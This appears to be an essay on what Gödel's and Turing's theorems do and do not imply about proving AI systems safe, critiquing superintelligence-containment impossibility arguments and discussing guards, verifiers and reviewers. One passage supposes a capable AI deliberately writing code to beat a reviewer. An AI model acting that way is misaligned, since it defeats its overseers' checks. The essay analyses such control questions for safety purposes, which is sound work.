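# What incompleteness results do and do not imply about proving AI systems safe

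## Safety claims, formal proofs and the theorems that limit them

Incompleteness and undecidability theorems are results in mathematical logic that limit what formal proof and mechanical calculation can achieve. Kurt Gödel published the first of them in 1931. He proved that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and explicit enough for a machine to work with, leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor refutable. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no computing machine can predict the long-run behaviour of every other machine. Henry Gordon Rice generalised Turing's result in 1953, and Gregory Chaitin later found a related limit on proofs about how far a string of symbols can be compressed. Meanwhile, computer scientists learned to prove formally that a given program never does some specified bad thing, in enough detail for another program to check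 the proof. People who write about AI safety sometimes combine these two lines of work and conclude that nobody can prove an AI system safe. Whether that follows depends on exactly what the theorems say and what kind of claim "this system is safe" is.

### Theories and proofs

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, stated precisely enough that a computer can check a proof without using the meanings of the symbols. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. For example, two axioms about addition are x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y), where S(y) means "the number after y". To prove that 1 + 1 = 2, we write 1 as S(0) and 2 as S(S(0)). The second axiom gives S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0), and the first gives S(0) + 0 = S(0). Substituting the latter equation into the former gives S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)), which means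 1 + 1 = 2.

Checking a formal proof is routine. Fenner (2007), in *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users*, estimates that a student who did well in a compilers course could write a proof checker in a few weeks. Because proofs are finite strings of text, a program can go through all strings in order of length, keep those that pass the checker, and so eventually list every theorem of the theory.

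Three theories come up often. Robinson arithmetic (Q) has a few axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, including the two above. Peano arithmetic (PA) adds induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. The set theory ZFC is far stronger and suffices for nearly all ordinary mathematics.

A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Adding the axiom 0 = 1 to Q makes it inconsistent, because Q already proves that 0 and 1 differ. An inconsistent theory is useless for proving safety, because every statement follows from a contradiction, so the theory would prove every system both safe and unsafe. A theory is *sound* if everything it proves about numbers and programs is true. Soundness is a stronger requirement than consistency. A theory whose only axiom is "1 + 1 = 3" is consistent, because nothing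 else in it contradicts that axiom, but it is unsound.

A statement is *independent* of a theory if the theory neither proves nor refutes it. For example, "0 + x = x for every number x" is independent of Q, even though x + 0 = x is one of Q's axioms. Q proves each case separately (0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, and so on) but not the general statement, which PA proves in a few lines by induction. Independence is therefore always relative to a theory, and a statement that is independent of one theory may not be independent of another.

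A class of questions is *undecidable* if no single program answers every case correctly. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no program can tell for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients whether it has an integer solution. Individual cases can still be easy. The equation x² + y² = 3, for example, has no integer solution because the only squares up to 3 are 0 and 1. A single question is never undecidable in this sense, because either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. Logicians also call independent statements "undecidable", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns against confusing the two senses. Here the word applies only to classes.

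### The form of a safety claim

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. It defines a safety property as a requirement that, whenever a run breaks it, is broken at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair the damage. One of its examples is mutual exclusion, which requires that two processes never be in their critical sections (the stretches of code that only one may run at a time) simultaneously. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) uses a similar test, that one can point to the place where a run violates a safety property. The requirement "x eventually equals 3" fails this test because x may still become 3 however long it has taken other values, so only the whole infinite run could show a violation. Computer scientists call requirements of that kind liveness properties. "The system shuts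 down at some time after the order" is also a liveness property, but adding a deadline, such as "within ten seconds of the order", makes it a safety property.

For a system S, then, a safety claim has this form:

∀x ∀t ¬Bad(S, x, t)

The safety claim is that, for every input x and every step t, S does not produce the bad outcome on input x at step t. A stated model of the surroundings determines which inputs are allowed, and a specification defines what counts as bad. A program must also be able to settle each case by running S on x for t steps and inspecting the record, an assumption that Alpern and Schneider's definition does not include.

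A search can refute such a claim but cannot prove it. If S is unsafe, some pair (x, t) shows this, and a program will eventually find that pair by running S on the first input for one step, then on the first two inputs for two steps, and so on. If S is safe, the search never ends, because infinitely many cases remain unchecked after any number of clean runs.

A finite proof can cover infinitely many cases. Suppose a program keeps a running total that starts at 0, and at each step it adds either 2 or 4, depending on its input. The bad outcome is a total of 7. Testing can't cover every possible sequence of 2s and 4s, but we can prove that none of them leads to 7. The total starts even, and adding 2 or 4 keeps it even, so it can never be 7, which is odd. Alpern and Schneider note that proofs of safety properties rest on arguments like this, which computer scientists call invariance arguments.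 Such an argument relies on a fact that is true at the start, stays true after every step, and rules out the bad outcome. Finding that fact is the hard part when the program is complicated.

Robinson arithmetic (Q) can verify any finite run of any program, so it can refute any false safety claim by verifying a bad run. A consistent theory containing Q therefore never proves a false safety claim, since it would then contradict itself. This means that relying on a proof of safety requires the theory to be consistent, but not fully sound. A safety claim that is independent of such a theory must also be true, because the theory would have refuted it if there were a bad run. If a system's safety claim is independent of Peano arithmetic (PA), for example, the system is safe under the stated model and specification, even though PA does not prove it.

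### Turing's theorem and Rice's

The modern form of the halting theorem is that no program, given the text of any program P and any input x, always stops and correctly reports whether P halts on x. Programs here are written in a general-purpose language and run with unlimited memory.

Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program halts on a given input. We could then use H to write a program D, which takes the text of a program P and uses H to check whether P halts when given its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever. If H outputs "does not halt", D stops. Now suppose we run D on its own text. If D halts, H must have output "does not halt", and if D loops forever, H must have output "halts". H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist. The University of Washington's *Lecture 5* uses a close variant, in which the constructed program computes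 another program's output and then reverses it.

Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, proved that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a given symbol. He derived this from his main result, which concerned machines that print digits forever. If printing the symbol represents a bad outcome, this is a theorem about safety claims. Turing did not discuss halting, but the same limit on safety claims follows from the halting problem. For any program P and input x, one can build a system that runs P on x, with every outward action disabled, and produces the bad outcome if and when P halts. That system is safe exactly when P never halts on x. A program that correctly judged the safety of all systems would therefore decide halting, which no program can do.

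Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of halting to any property that depends only on what a program computes, so that two programs with the same outputs on the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. If some programs have the property and some lack it, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. To prove this, we can assume that a program that never outputs anything lacks the property, since otherwise we can work with the opposite property. Some program A has the property. Given a program P and an input x, we can build a new program that first runs P on x and then behaves like A. The new program has the property exactly when P halts on x, so a program that could decide the property could also decide halting, which is impossible.

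The theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a thousand lines or contains a loop, and many of those are easy to answer. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stated the result for the sets of numbers that programs list, and added a remark that later accounts tend to omit: "there will exist special methods for particular functions". He also showed that programs that halt on every input are no easier to analyze as a class. Given any program P, one can write a second program that, on input t, runs P for t steps and outputs 1 if P has halted by then and 0 otherwise. The second program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs 1 is the same as deciding whether P halts. The difficulty comes from the infinite range of inputs, which remains even when every run is guaranteed to end.

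### Gödel's two theorems

Suppose that, for every program P and input x, a sound formal theory T containing Q proved either "P halts on x" or "P does not halt on x". A program could then decide halting by listing the proofs of T until one of the two statements appeared. One of them would have to appear, by assumption, and it would be true because T is sound. But no program can decide halting, so for some P and x, T proves neither statement.

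This is a form of Gödel's first theorem, and Aaronson presents it that way in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*. Turing used a closely related observation in 1936, when he noted that if every formula of a certain logic were either provable or refutable, a machine that listed the provable formulas could decide which formulas are provable. In *Gödel Incompleteness Revisited*, Lafitte generalizes the argument from halting to any set of numbers that a program can list but no program can decide.

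P never halts on x, because if it did halt, the finite run would give a proof in T that it halts, and T contains no such proof. So "P never halts on x" is true but not provable in T. The construction above converts P into a safe system whose safety claim is independent of T.

Fenner describes such a program, which we can call Search, and thinks a good student would need about a month to write it. Search takes the text of a program P, looks through all the proofs in T for one that P does not halt on its own text, and halts if it finds one. If Search halted on its own text, it would have found a proof in T that it does not halt. But T could also prove that it does halt, by tracing the finite run, so T would be inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, Search runs forever on its own text and T does not prove that it does. This argument assumes only that T is consistent. Assuming that T is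 sound also shows that T does not prove the false statement that Search halts on its own text. Salehi and Seraji (2016), in *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property*, track these hypotheses through several proofs of the theorem, including one by the logician Stephen Kleene that also computes the unprovable statement from a description of T.

The first incompleteness theorem, in the version J. Barkley Rosser proved in 1936, is that if T is a consistent formal theory containing Q, then some statement in the language of T is independent of T. Gödel's original version assumed somewhat more than consistency.

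Popular accounts loosen the hypotheses of the incompleteness theorem. Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, writes of there being no finite set of axioms from which everything follows. The theorem requires that a program can recognise each axiom, so it also covers PA and ZFC, which have infinitely many. Without that condition the theorem fails. A theory that takes every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom is sound and complete (it leaves no statement independent), but no program can recognise its axioms. The theorem also requires the theory to contain enough arithmetic, such as Q. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, does not contain Q. It is complete, and a program can decide every statement in it.

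Gödel's second theorem concerns Con(T), the standard arithmetical rendering of "T is consistent". If T is a consistent formal theory that contains somewhat more arithmetic than Q (PA is ample), then T does not prove Con(T). Fenner makes Con(T) concrete with a program that searches the proofs of T for a contradiction and stops if it finds one. Con(T) is the claim that this program never stops, so it has the same form as a safety claim. The theorem holds because T can reproduce the reasoning about Search, and so proves "if T is consistent, then Search never halts on its own text". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove the conclusion that Search never halts on its own text, which T does not prove.

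The second incompleteness theorem applies to standard statements of a theory T's consistency, meaning those that express "provable in T" in a way that satisfies certain natural conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Rosser expressed "provable in T" differently. His version picks out the same statements as long as T is consistent, yet T can prove its own "consistency" when it is stated this way. Löb's theorem, which is about which statements of the form "if T proves A, then A" T can prove, depends on the same conditions on provability.

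One can add an unproved truth to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory then proves that truth, but there are other truths it cannot prove. One can also add the false statement "Search halts on its own text". Fenner points out that the resulting theory is unsound, but consistent if T is. It is a less artificial example of a consistent but unsound theory than the one in which 1 + 1 = 3.

### Three claims and their quantifiers

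Write Safe(S) for the safety claim of a system S. It is easy to run together three quite different statements about proof and safety.

The *no-judge claim* is that for every program J there is a system S on which J gives a wrong safety verdict or none at all (∀J ∃S). This is a theorem, proved by the construction that turns halting questions into safety questions.

The *gap claim*, which is also a theorem, is that for every consistent formal theory T containing Q, there is a safe system S such that T does not prove Safe(S) (∀T ∃S).

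The *no-proof claim* is that, for one particular system S₀, perhaps one that somebody proposes to switch on, no acceptable theory T proves Safe(S₀) (∀T, with S₀ fixed). A theory is acceptable if people have good reason to think it consistent. If S₀ is unsafe, the claim is true for an uninteresting reason. If S₀ is safe, the claim would be remarkable if true, but neither theorem implies it.

The inference fails because of the order of the quantifiers. Even if every exam in a school has some pupil who fails it, Maria may pass them all. In the no-judge claim S may change with J, and in the gap claim S may change with T, but in the no-proof claim S stays fixed while T varies. The program that adds 2s and 4s is a counterexample to the inference, since both theorems hold and yet PA proves that the program's total never reaches 7.

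A somewhat stronger gap claim holds if one program can list the axioms of all acceptable theories and the combined theory is consistent. The gap claim then applies to the combined theory, so there is a single safe system whose safety no acceptable theory proves. The quantifiers are now in the stronger order (∃S ∀T), but the theorem still guarantees only that some such system exists, typically one built from a search through the combined theory's own proofs. Showing that S₀ is such a system would require a fact about S₀ that the theorem does not supply.

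Unprovability alone cannot support the no-proof claim either. For any safe S₀, PA with Safe(S₀) added as an axiom is a sound formal theory that proves Safe(S₀) in one line. Such a proof would reassure nobody, because it gives no reason to believe the new axiom. Whether there is such a reason depends on the system and on what people can find out about it. Turing noticed something similar in 1936 about the sequence that records, machine by machine, which machines go on printing digits forever. No single process computes the whole sequence, but as far as he knew, any given number of its figures might still be calculable, with an essentially new method needed each time the old ones ran out.

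## From no test for all programs to no proof for one

The usual argument against provable safety is that no program can decide for every program whether it is safe, an advanced AI system is a program, and so nobody can prove that an advanced AI system is safe. The first premise is true. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known version of the argument. The paper is about superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than the best human minds, but many press summaries took it to refute the idea of building any complex AI without unintended consequences.

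### The reduction, line by line

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as one that runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the result. They define a function Harm(R, D), which returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE otherwise. A second function, Control(R, D), calls Harm and lets R run only if the answer is FALSE. They define containing the machine as having a working Control function.

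To prove that nobody can write Harm, they introduce a program called HaltHarm. It takes the text of any program T and an input I, and has two lines:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans().

HarmHumans() stands for some explicit procedure that harms people and finishes in a finite time. Line 1 harms nobody, because T only calculates and has no connection to the outside world. The machine reaches line 2 only if line 1 finishes, so a correct Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) would be TRUE exactly when T halts on I. Harm would then solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so Harm cannot exist. Control cannot exist either, because what it blocks would reveal the answer to Harm.

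The proof correctly establishes that no program gives the right verdict on every pair of program and input. This is the no-judge claim applied to a particular bad outcome. Alfonseca and colleagues state the limits of such results accurately in their glossary, noting that the halting theorem makes some programs unpredictable, but not all. The preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), lacks that entry, and its abstract calls "containment" impossible where the published abstract has "total containment".

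Even total containment is narrower here than the phrase suggests, because Control must decide before R starts. A guard that watches R while it runs has an easier job. It can contain HaltHarm by letting line 1 run indefinitely and stopping the machine if it ever reaches line 2, without having to work out whether T halts. The same method works on any program, provided that the guard can recognise a bad action just before it happens and that stopping does no harm. The guarded program is then safe whatever is inside it, and if the original program was already safe, the guarded one does exactly the same things a little more slowly. Real harm rarely comes as a labelled instruction, so this doesn't show how to contain a superintelligence. But it does show that the halting theorem alone is not enough to get from "nobody can write Harm" to "nobody can contain the machine".

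Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which they state as saying that every non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable, and they give "display superintelligence" as an example. They omit the condition that the property must depend only on what the machine computes. *Rice's Theorem*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the simple exception of halting within five steps, which can be checked by running the program for five steps. If intelligence depends partly on how quickly or by what method a machine finds its answers, Rice's theorem does not cover it. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), a formal reply to Alfonseca and colleagues, objects more broadly that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether such a trait is undecidable. This matters less for harm, because the HaltHarm construction does not depend on Rice's theorem.

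In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with busy beavers. A busy beaver is a machine that starts on a blank tape, eventually halts, and leaves as many marks as any halting machine with the same number of internal states can leave. No program can identify the busy beavers of every size. The researchers pointed to about 40 machines with only five states that seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that all of them do, and checked the proof by computer. The general problem is still undecidable, but people settled these cases with methods devised for them. Alfonseca and colleagues note that undecidability does not prevent an answer for a given number of states, and only means that the method has to grow more complex as the number rises.

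### The Cambridge reply

Jaime Sevilla and John Burden responded to the paper for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge a few weeks after it came out. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) mainly argues that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable, and researchers have formally verified an operating system. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

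Others have made the same reply by pointing out how much else the argument would rule out. A commenter in the forum discussion *Design, implement and verify* remarks that it would seem to forbid writing any useful software. Programmers, the commenter says, develop a program together with an understanding of why it works, rather than starting with an arbitrary program and trying to prove that it does what they want. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the example of calculators in an essay for a contest on the future of AI. Reliable calculators exist even though no general method can tell whether a program will behave like a calculator, because somebody could write one that does so only if some other program halts.

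The mistake is easiest to see in *The hard problem of hard alignment*, a blog post that applies the reduction to language models. It constructs a trivial "LLM" that advocates violence exactly when a given program halts, correctly infers that no oracle can judge every such model, and then declares it a mathematical fact that preventing LLMs from advocating violence is impossible. A model that can only choose between ten fixed weather reports is a counterexample, because reading the ten reports is enough to prove that it will never advocate violence. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* makes the same mistake when it goes from the undecidability of harm in general to the impossibility of containing a superintelligent system.

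CSER's distinction between arbitrary and particular programs is right but needs a little more care than the reply gives it. In the reduction, HaltHarm is itself one particular program, and only its input varies. No algorithm can sort its harmful inputs from its harmless ones, so someone could object that studying one program at a time doesn't avoid the problem. But a safety claim covers all the allowed inputs together. If every input is allowed, the claim that HaltHarm is safe is false, because any program that stops immediately is an input that causes harm. People can therefore know that a system is unsafe without being able to list the inputs that make it cause harm.

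### Running any program, and acting on the result

Alfonseca and colleagues saw that their theorem about arbitrary programs did not yet apply to a superintelligence, so they added an assumption to make it apply. They argue that because R and the state of the world are arbitrarily complex, R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine (a machine that can run any program), and D must include every input such a machine could take. They also assume that R is written in a language that includes the operation HarmHumans(). They conclude that a superintelligent machine is in effect a superset of all Turing machines, and that no program can compute how to contain it.

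This assumption could mean that R *can simulate* any program, which is plausible and undemanding. A laptop with enough memory can do it, and so can a patient person with pencil and paper, as Turing pointed out in a remark that both the paper and the CSER reply quote. But the ability to simulate any program implies nothing about harm. Suppose a program U reads any T and I, runs T on I, and writes the result to a file. U can simulate every program, and no algorithm can decide in general whether it will finish. Yet there is a one-line proof that U never harms anyone, on the paper's own understanding of harm, because U never calls HarmHumans(). Alfonseca and colleagues depend on this fact, since line 1 of HaltHarm simulates an arbitrary program and their reduction works only if that line is harmless. The language of R does contain a harmful operation, but a program doesn't have to use every instruction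 in its language.

The other reading is that R *will act on* the output of any program, even if that means harming people. The set of harmful inputs is then undecidable. But the proof that R is unsafe is again very short, because R harms people whenever someone gives it a suitable program that halts.

The argument needed a system that might well be safe but whose safety nobody can prove, and neither reading provides one. Producing one requires a contrived mixture in which the surroundings of a HaltHarm-type machine only ever supply it with one program, and that program runs forever although the theory in use does not prove that it does. This repeats the gap claim without connecting it to a system that anyone wants to build.

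CSER's own answer to the assumption is that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. The problems people care about are not arbitrary, and a sensible system would run routines that are likely to finish and to help. This answer gives up too much, because present-day AI agents routinely write and run code in general-purpose languages and would be much less useful without that ability. The example of U suggests a weaker requirement. The system may run any code, so long as its harmful options do not depend on the results. If a payment system rejects every transfer above $100, an agent that can pay only through that system never transfers more than $100 at once, whatever programs it ran while deciding.

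Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum overlook this when they write that, strictly speaking, developers can show safety only for systems that are unable to implement every Turing machine. They add that language models are probably not among these systems, citing Dale Schuurmans's result that a language model with external memory can carry out any computation. Kuhn's shorter sequel, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, requires instead that the system not implement or "make use of" arbitrary Turing machines. If making use of a program means running it, U is a counterexample, but if it means letting harm depend on whatever the program does, the requirement is correct and a designer can try to meet it. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more convincing when they say that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to deploy the system. But the halting theorem doesn't change that burden, and it gives no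 reason to think that a developer who accepts the burden must fail.

Alfonseca and colleagues consider formal verification but dismiss it for superintelligence because it handles only highly restricted programs and inputs. A superintelligence, they argue, would use a Turing-complete language (one in which people can write any program) and take the state of the world as its input. Neither a Turing-complete language nor an unlimited range of inputs rules out a proof in principle, as the program that adds 2s and 4s shows. The state of the world is a much more serious obstacle, because a proof needs a description of it. This modelling problem would remain even if halting were decidable.

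### Verifiers that may answer "don't know"

The theorem rules out a procedure that correctly answers "safe" or "unsafe" for every program in a finite time. A verifier doesn't have to reach a verdict every time. A simple verifier takes a system and a specification and searches through the proofs of PA up to some fixed length. If it finds a proof of the safety claim, it accepts the system, and otherwise it answers "don't know". The search always ends. Since a consistent theory containing Q proves no false safety claims, the verifier never accepts an unsafe system, provided PA is consistent. A commenter on *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* makes the corresponding point about computer security, that the halting problem rules out a program that can take any piece of code and reliably pronounce it secure or insecure.

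Suppose a program submits its own text to a verifier, harms people if the verifier accepts it, and otherwise does nothing. A verifier that must return "safe" or "unsafe" will be wrong either way, because "safe" triggers the harm and "unsafe" prevents it. A verifier that can also return "don't know" can avoid a false statement, but the program then does nothing, so the verifier has failed to accept a safe program. Fred Cohen used a similar program in the 1980s to prove that no program can detect every computer virus without false alarms.

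Every verifier of this sort must reject infinitely many safe systems. If it rejected only finitely many, adding those to the systems it accepts and calling everything else unsafe would correctly classify every system, which is impossible. But for each safe system, some verifier accepts it as a special case. As with adding Safe(S₀) as an axiom, the exception is worth nothing without a reason to trust it. The theorem doesn't establish how many of the rejected systems anyone would want.

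A cruder verifier illustrates how safe programs get rejected. Suppose that a program can do harm only by calling HarmHumans(), and that the verifier accepts any program whose text contains no such call and rejects the rest. This verifier is fast and never accepts a harmful program. But it rejects the program "if 1 + 1 = 3, then HarmHumans()", which is safe because the condition is never true. A better verifier would work out the arithmetic and accept. It might still reject a program that searches for positive whole numbers with a³ + b³ = c³ and calls HarmHumans() if it finds any. That program is also safe, but the verifier would need a proof from number theory to accept it. However much the verifier is improved, there will always be another safe program that requires a proof it can't supply.

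Programmers routinely have working programs rejected and hardly notice. A Java compiler rejects any program that might, by the compiler's simple rules, read a local variable before it has a value. Some of these programs would have run correctly, but the programmer can satisfy the compiler by giving the variable a starting value. The guard described earlier allows a similar rewrite of every safe program, provided the guard can recognise bad actions in advance and stop harmlessly. The guarded version does the same things as the original and a simple verifier can accept it, so the verifier rules out some program texts but no useful behaviour.

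The problem is worse when the developer can't rewrite the program. A developer with a finished system, a vague notion of harm and no idea how to begin a proof will get "don't know" every time, and so can't use the system at all. A verifier that returns "don't know" for every program is perfectly safe, but it has the same drawback that Alfonseca and colleagues see in sealing a superintelligence off completely, which is that nobody benefits from the system.

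In their published version, Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate solutions, and say that the best case is then an error rate that is arbitrarily small but above zero. Haider adopts this as a policy recommendation to give up on perfect containment and accept approximations. Some error is unavoidable for a procedure that must always answer yes or no. But a verifier that can abstain can fail to accept many safe systems while accepting no unsafe ones, so the halting theorem does not force anyone to tolerate a small rate of false acceptances. False acceptances could still come from a bug in the proof checker or a bad specification, but those risks don't depend on the halting theorem.

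### Guarantees about behaviour that nobody can predict

A closely related argument relies on unpredictability instead of undecidability. A passage in Mind Matters (2019) pairs Rice's theorem with Stephen Wolfram's computational irreducibility, the idea that some programs behave in such complex ways that the only way to learn what they do is to run them. This can lead to the conclusion that safety cannot be guaranteed, because a guarantee requires a prediction, and making the prediction would require running the system before anyone knows that running it is safe. Haider quotes Klein making a similar point, that nobody can verify the safety of a system capable of "truly unexpected behaviour".

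Suppose a chess program chooses its move in three stages. It lists the legal moves, runs a search of any complexity to get a recommended move, and checks whether that move is on the list. It plays the recommended move if so and the first move on the list if not. As long as the code that makes the list follows the rules of chess, the program never makes an illegal move. The proof depends only on the list and the final check, so it would stay the same if the search were replaced by one that beats every human, or by one that no human understands. The proof holds even though nobody can predict the program's moves against a strong opponent, since anyone who could would play as well as the program does.

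Irreducibility doesn't change this. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find a file's SHA-256 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, is to do the computation, but everyone knows beforehand that the hash will be 256 bits long. Klein's remark is true by definition if "unexpected" means that a system might do anything at all, but false if it means that nobody knows which of the permitted things the system will do.

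Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept much of this. They agree that safety does not require knowing the next move of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. What one does have to predict, they say, is whether the system's behaviour tends to lead to outcomes in some target set, such as those in which humanity survives. The proof about the chess program is a prediction of exactly that coarse kind. But they have a further argument that no such prediction is possible for a highly intelligent system, and this one is about particular systems, so the distinction between arbitrary and particular programs does not answer it. It goes as follows:

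1. No intelligent system can know the result of its own deliberation for certain before it has gone through the deliberation.
2. If there were an algorithm that predicted whether a sufficiently intelligent system would be safe, the system could run the algorithm on itself and so know the result of its deliberation in advance.
3. Therefore there is no such algorithm.

They support the second premise by arguing that the algorithm would have to be simpler than the system it applies to, and that an intelligent system can use anything sufficiently simpler than itself. They present the first premise as an intuition and grant that it fails for merely probable predictions, since people can be fairly sure, without thinking it over, that they won't have ice cream for dinner.

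The argument uses "the result of its deliberation" for two different things, the choice itself and the set of options it falls within. The chess program could consult the proof that its next move will be legal and still have to work out which legal move to make. It can know that the result will fall within a set without knowing the result. The premises conflict only if the system is deliberating about whether to leave the set, for instance about whether to harm people. A system that keeps that question open is a poor candidate for a proof of safety, but the reason is that it might decide to do harm. To reach a conclusion about all intelligent systems, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would have to show that intelligence requires leaving every harmful option open, and they do not argue for that. They also doubt that anyone knows how to build a flexible learner with a specific incapacity. That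 practical worry is fair, since it is certainly harder to rule out harm by a general agent than to rule out illegal moves in chess.

The most prominent recent version of the argument comes from a research group led by Hector Zenil. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, published in PNAS Nexus, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) claim to prove from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that perfect alignment of AI systems with human values is mathematically impossible. ScienceBlog's *Why Perfect AI Alignment Is Mathematically Impossible* presented the idea to general readers with the line "You have to watch it run."

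The group had set out a version of the proof in a preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025). They ask whether an agent converges, meaning that its outputs settle down to a stable function of its inputs as it learns. They construct an agent that simulates a machine M on an input x. If M halts, the agent's output becomes constant, and if M never halts, the output keeps changing. Deciding whether this agent converges would therefore decide whether M halts. This is a standard reduction, and it is sound. But they then extend the conclusion to "any LLM AI agent", which again moves from a whole class to each of its members. It is easy to show that some agents converge, such as one that gives the same answer to every question.

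Convergence is also the wrong property. An agent can be harmless without converging, for example by alternating forever between two harmless answers, and it can also converge on harmful behavior. Nor is convergence a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because no finite part of a run can violate it. Outputs that have fluctuated for any length of time may still settle later.

The preprint separately argues from Gödel that no finite stack of controls can guarantee alignment. On this argument, a sufficiently general system will encounter true statements that its formal framework cannot prove. It will then have to rely on heuristics or outside data, and the outcome may be unpredictable. Any framework that people add to control the system will also be incomplete. But chess programs rely on heuristics in nearly every position, because they can't work out which move is best, and this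 doesn't affect whether their moves are legal. Similarly, a system that cannot settle many questions can still have a safe default for those cases. Each layer of control will leave some statements unproved, but the argument gives no reason to think that the safety claim is among them.

The experiments in the PNAS Nexus paper have little to do with the theorem. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues ran ten debates, on subjects such as euthanasia and the exploitation of the Earth's resources, with two groups of language models, one proprietary and one open. A human provocateur tried to sway the proprietary models, while two models with contrarian instructions tried to sway the open ones. Across 1,029 comments, the proprietary models seldom shifted their opinions and the open ones often did. Because each debate stopped after at most 50 comments or 45 minutes, anyone can tell whether a model's opinion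 changed during it by reading the comments.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues recommend accepting misalignment and having diverse agents compete so that none dominates. That may be a good idea, but their impossibility argument gives no reason to prefer it, because several programs running together amount to one larger program. If undecidability ruled out guarantees about a single agent, it would also rule out a guarantee that the competition stays balanced. They apply this reasoning to a central orchestrator, which they dismiss as just another agent beyond control, but not to the group as a whole.

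The unpredictability argument is partly right about cases that the chess example doesn't cover. Anyone can see from the board whether a move is legal when the program makes it, but whether the move is good depends on what happens afterwards, so nobody could prove that a program always wins by checking its moves against a list. Many of the harms that people fear from AI are more like losing than like making an illegal move. An agent's email, for example, may be harmless or disastrous depending on who reads it and what they do next. A proof about such outcomes needs assumptions about how the world responds, and the harder it is to foresee the system's plans, the more of the world those assumptions have to cover.

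### Judging whatever anyone submits

The no-judge claim matters in practice to app stores, which review programs from strangers, and to antivirus companies, which must give a verdict on every file they receive. The senders can study the rules and write programs to get around them, and some of these programs resemble HaltHarm. Malware authors sometimes put a long, pointless calculation before the attack, so that a scanner that runs suspicious files for a few minutes will detect nothing wrong. No reviewer can answer yes or no for every submission without any misses or false alarms.

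A reviewer who is allowed to refuse programs can avoid ever approving a bad one, but then the number of good ones approved depends largely on the submitters. Whoever wrote a large program is the person most likely to know a fact that an invariance argument could rest on. With the author's help, the reviewer only has to check a proof instead of searching for one that may not exist in the reviewer's theory. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) reach the corresponding conclusion for AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They argue that alignment is undecidable for an arbitrary model and should therefore come from the architecture.

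Trained neural networks are an awkward case because the developer may be willing to help an outside reviewer but have nothing to offer. Training adjusts a network's numbers until its outputs score well, but it doesn't produce an explanation of why the network will never do some particular thing. The developer can therefore know almost as little about this as the reviewer. This doesn't mean that such networks contain unsolvable halting problems. CSER is probably right that writing a program whose behaviour is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

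But a capable AI system could make that effort if it were writing code and wanted to get it past a reviewer. The reviewer would then be in the position the theorem describes, facing an author who knows the test and is trying to beat it. A verifier that abstains is the right tool here, because even a clever author can get only a "don't know" from it, unless the author finds a bug in the verifier or a harm missing from the specification.

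## Statements a theory cannot prove, and what a stronger theory adds

CSER replied to the halting argument that engineers need to prove only their own program safe, not judge arbitrary ones. This is right about the halting theorem, but a particular theory may still be unable to prove that a particular safe program is safe. For example, if the set theory ZFC is consistent, there is a short program that is safe but that ZFC cannot prove safe.

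### A program that searches for a contradiction

Let Z be a program that repeats two lines forever:

1. Work out the next theorem of ZFC.
2. If it is "0 = 1", run HarmHumans().

As before, HarmHumans() is the only harmful operation. Z is a version of Fenner's program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, but it calls HarmHumans() where Fenner's program would stop. Z eventually finds a proof of "0 = 1" if ZFC is inconsistent and never finds one otherwise, so Z is safe exactly when ZFC is consistent.

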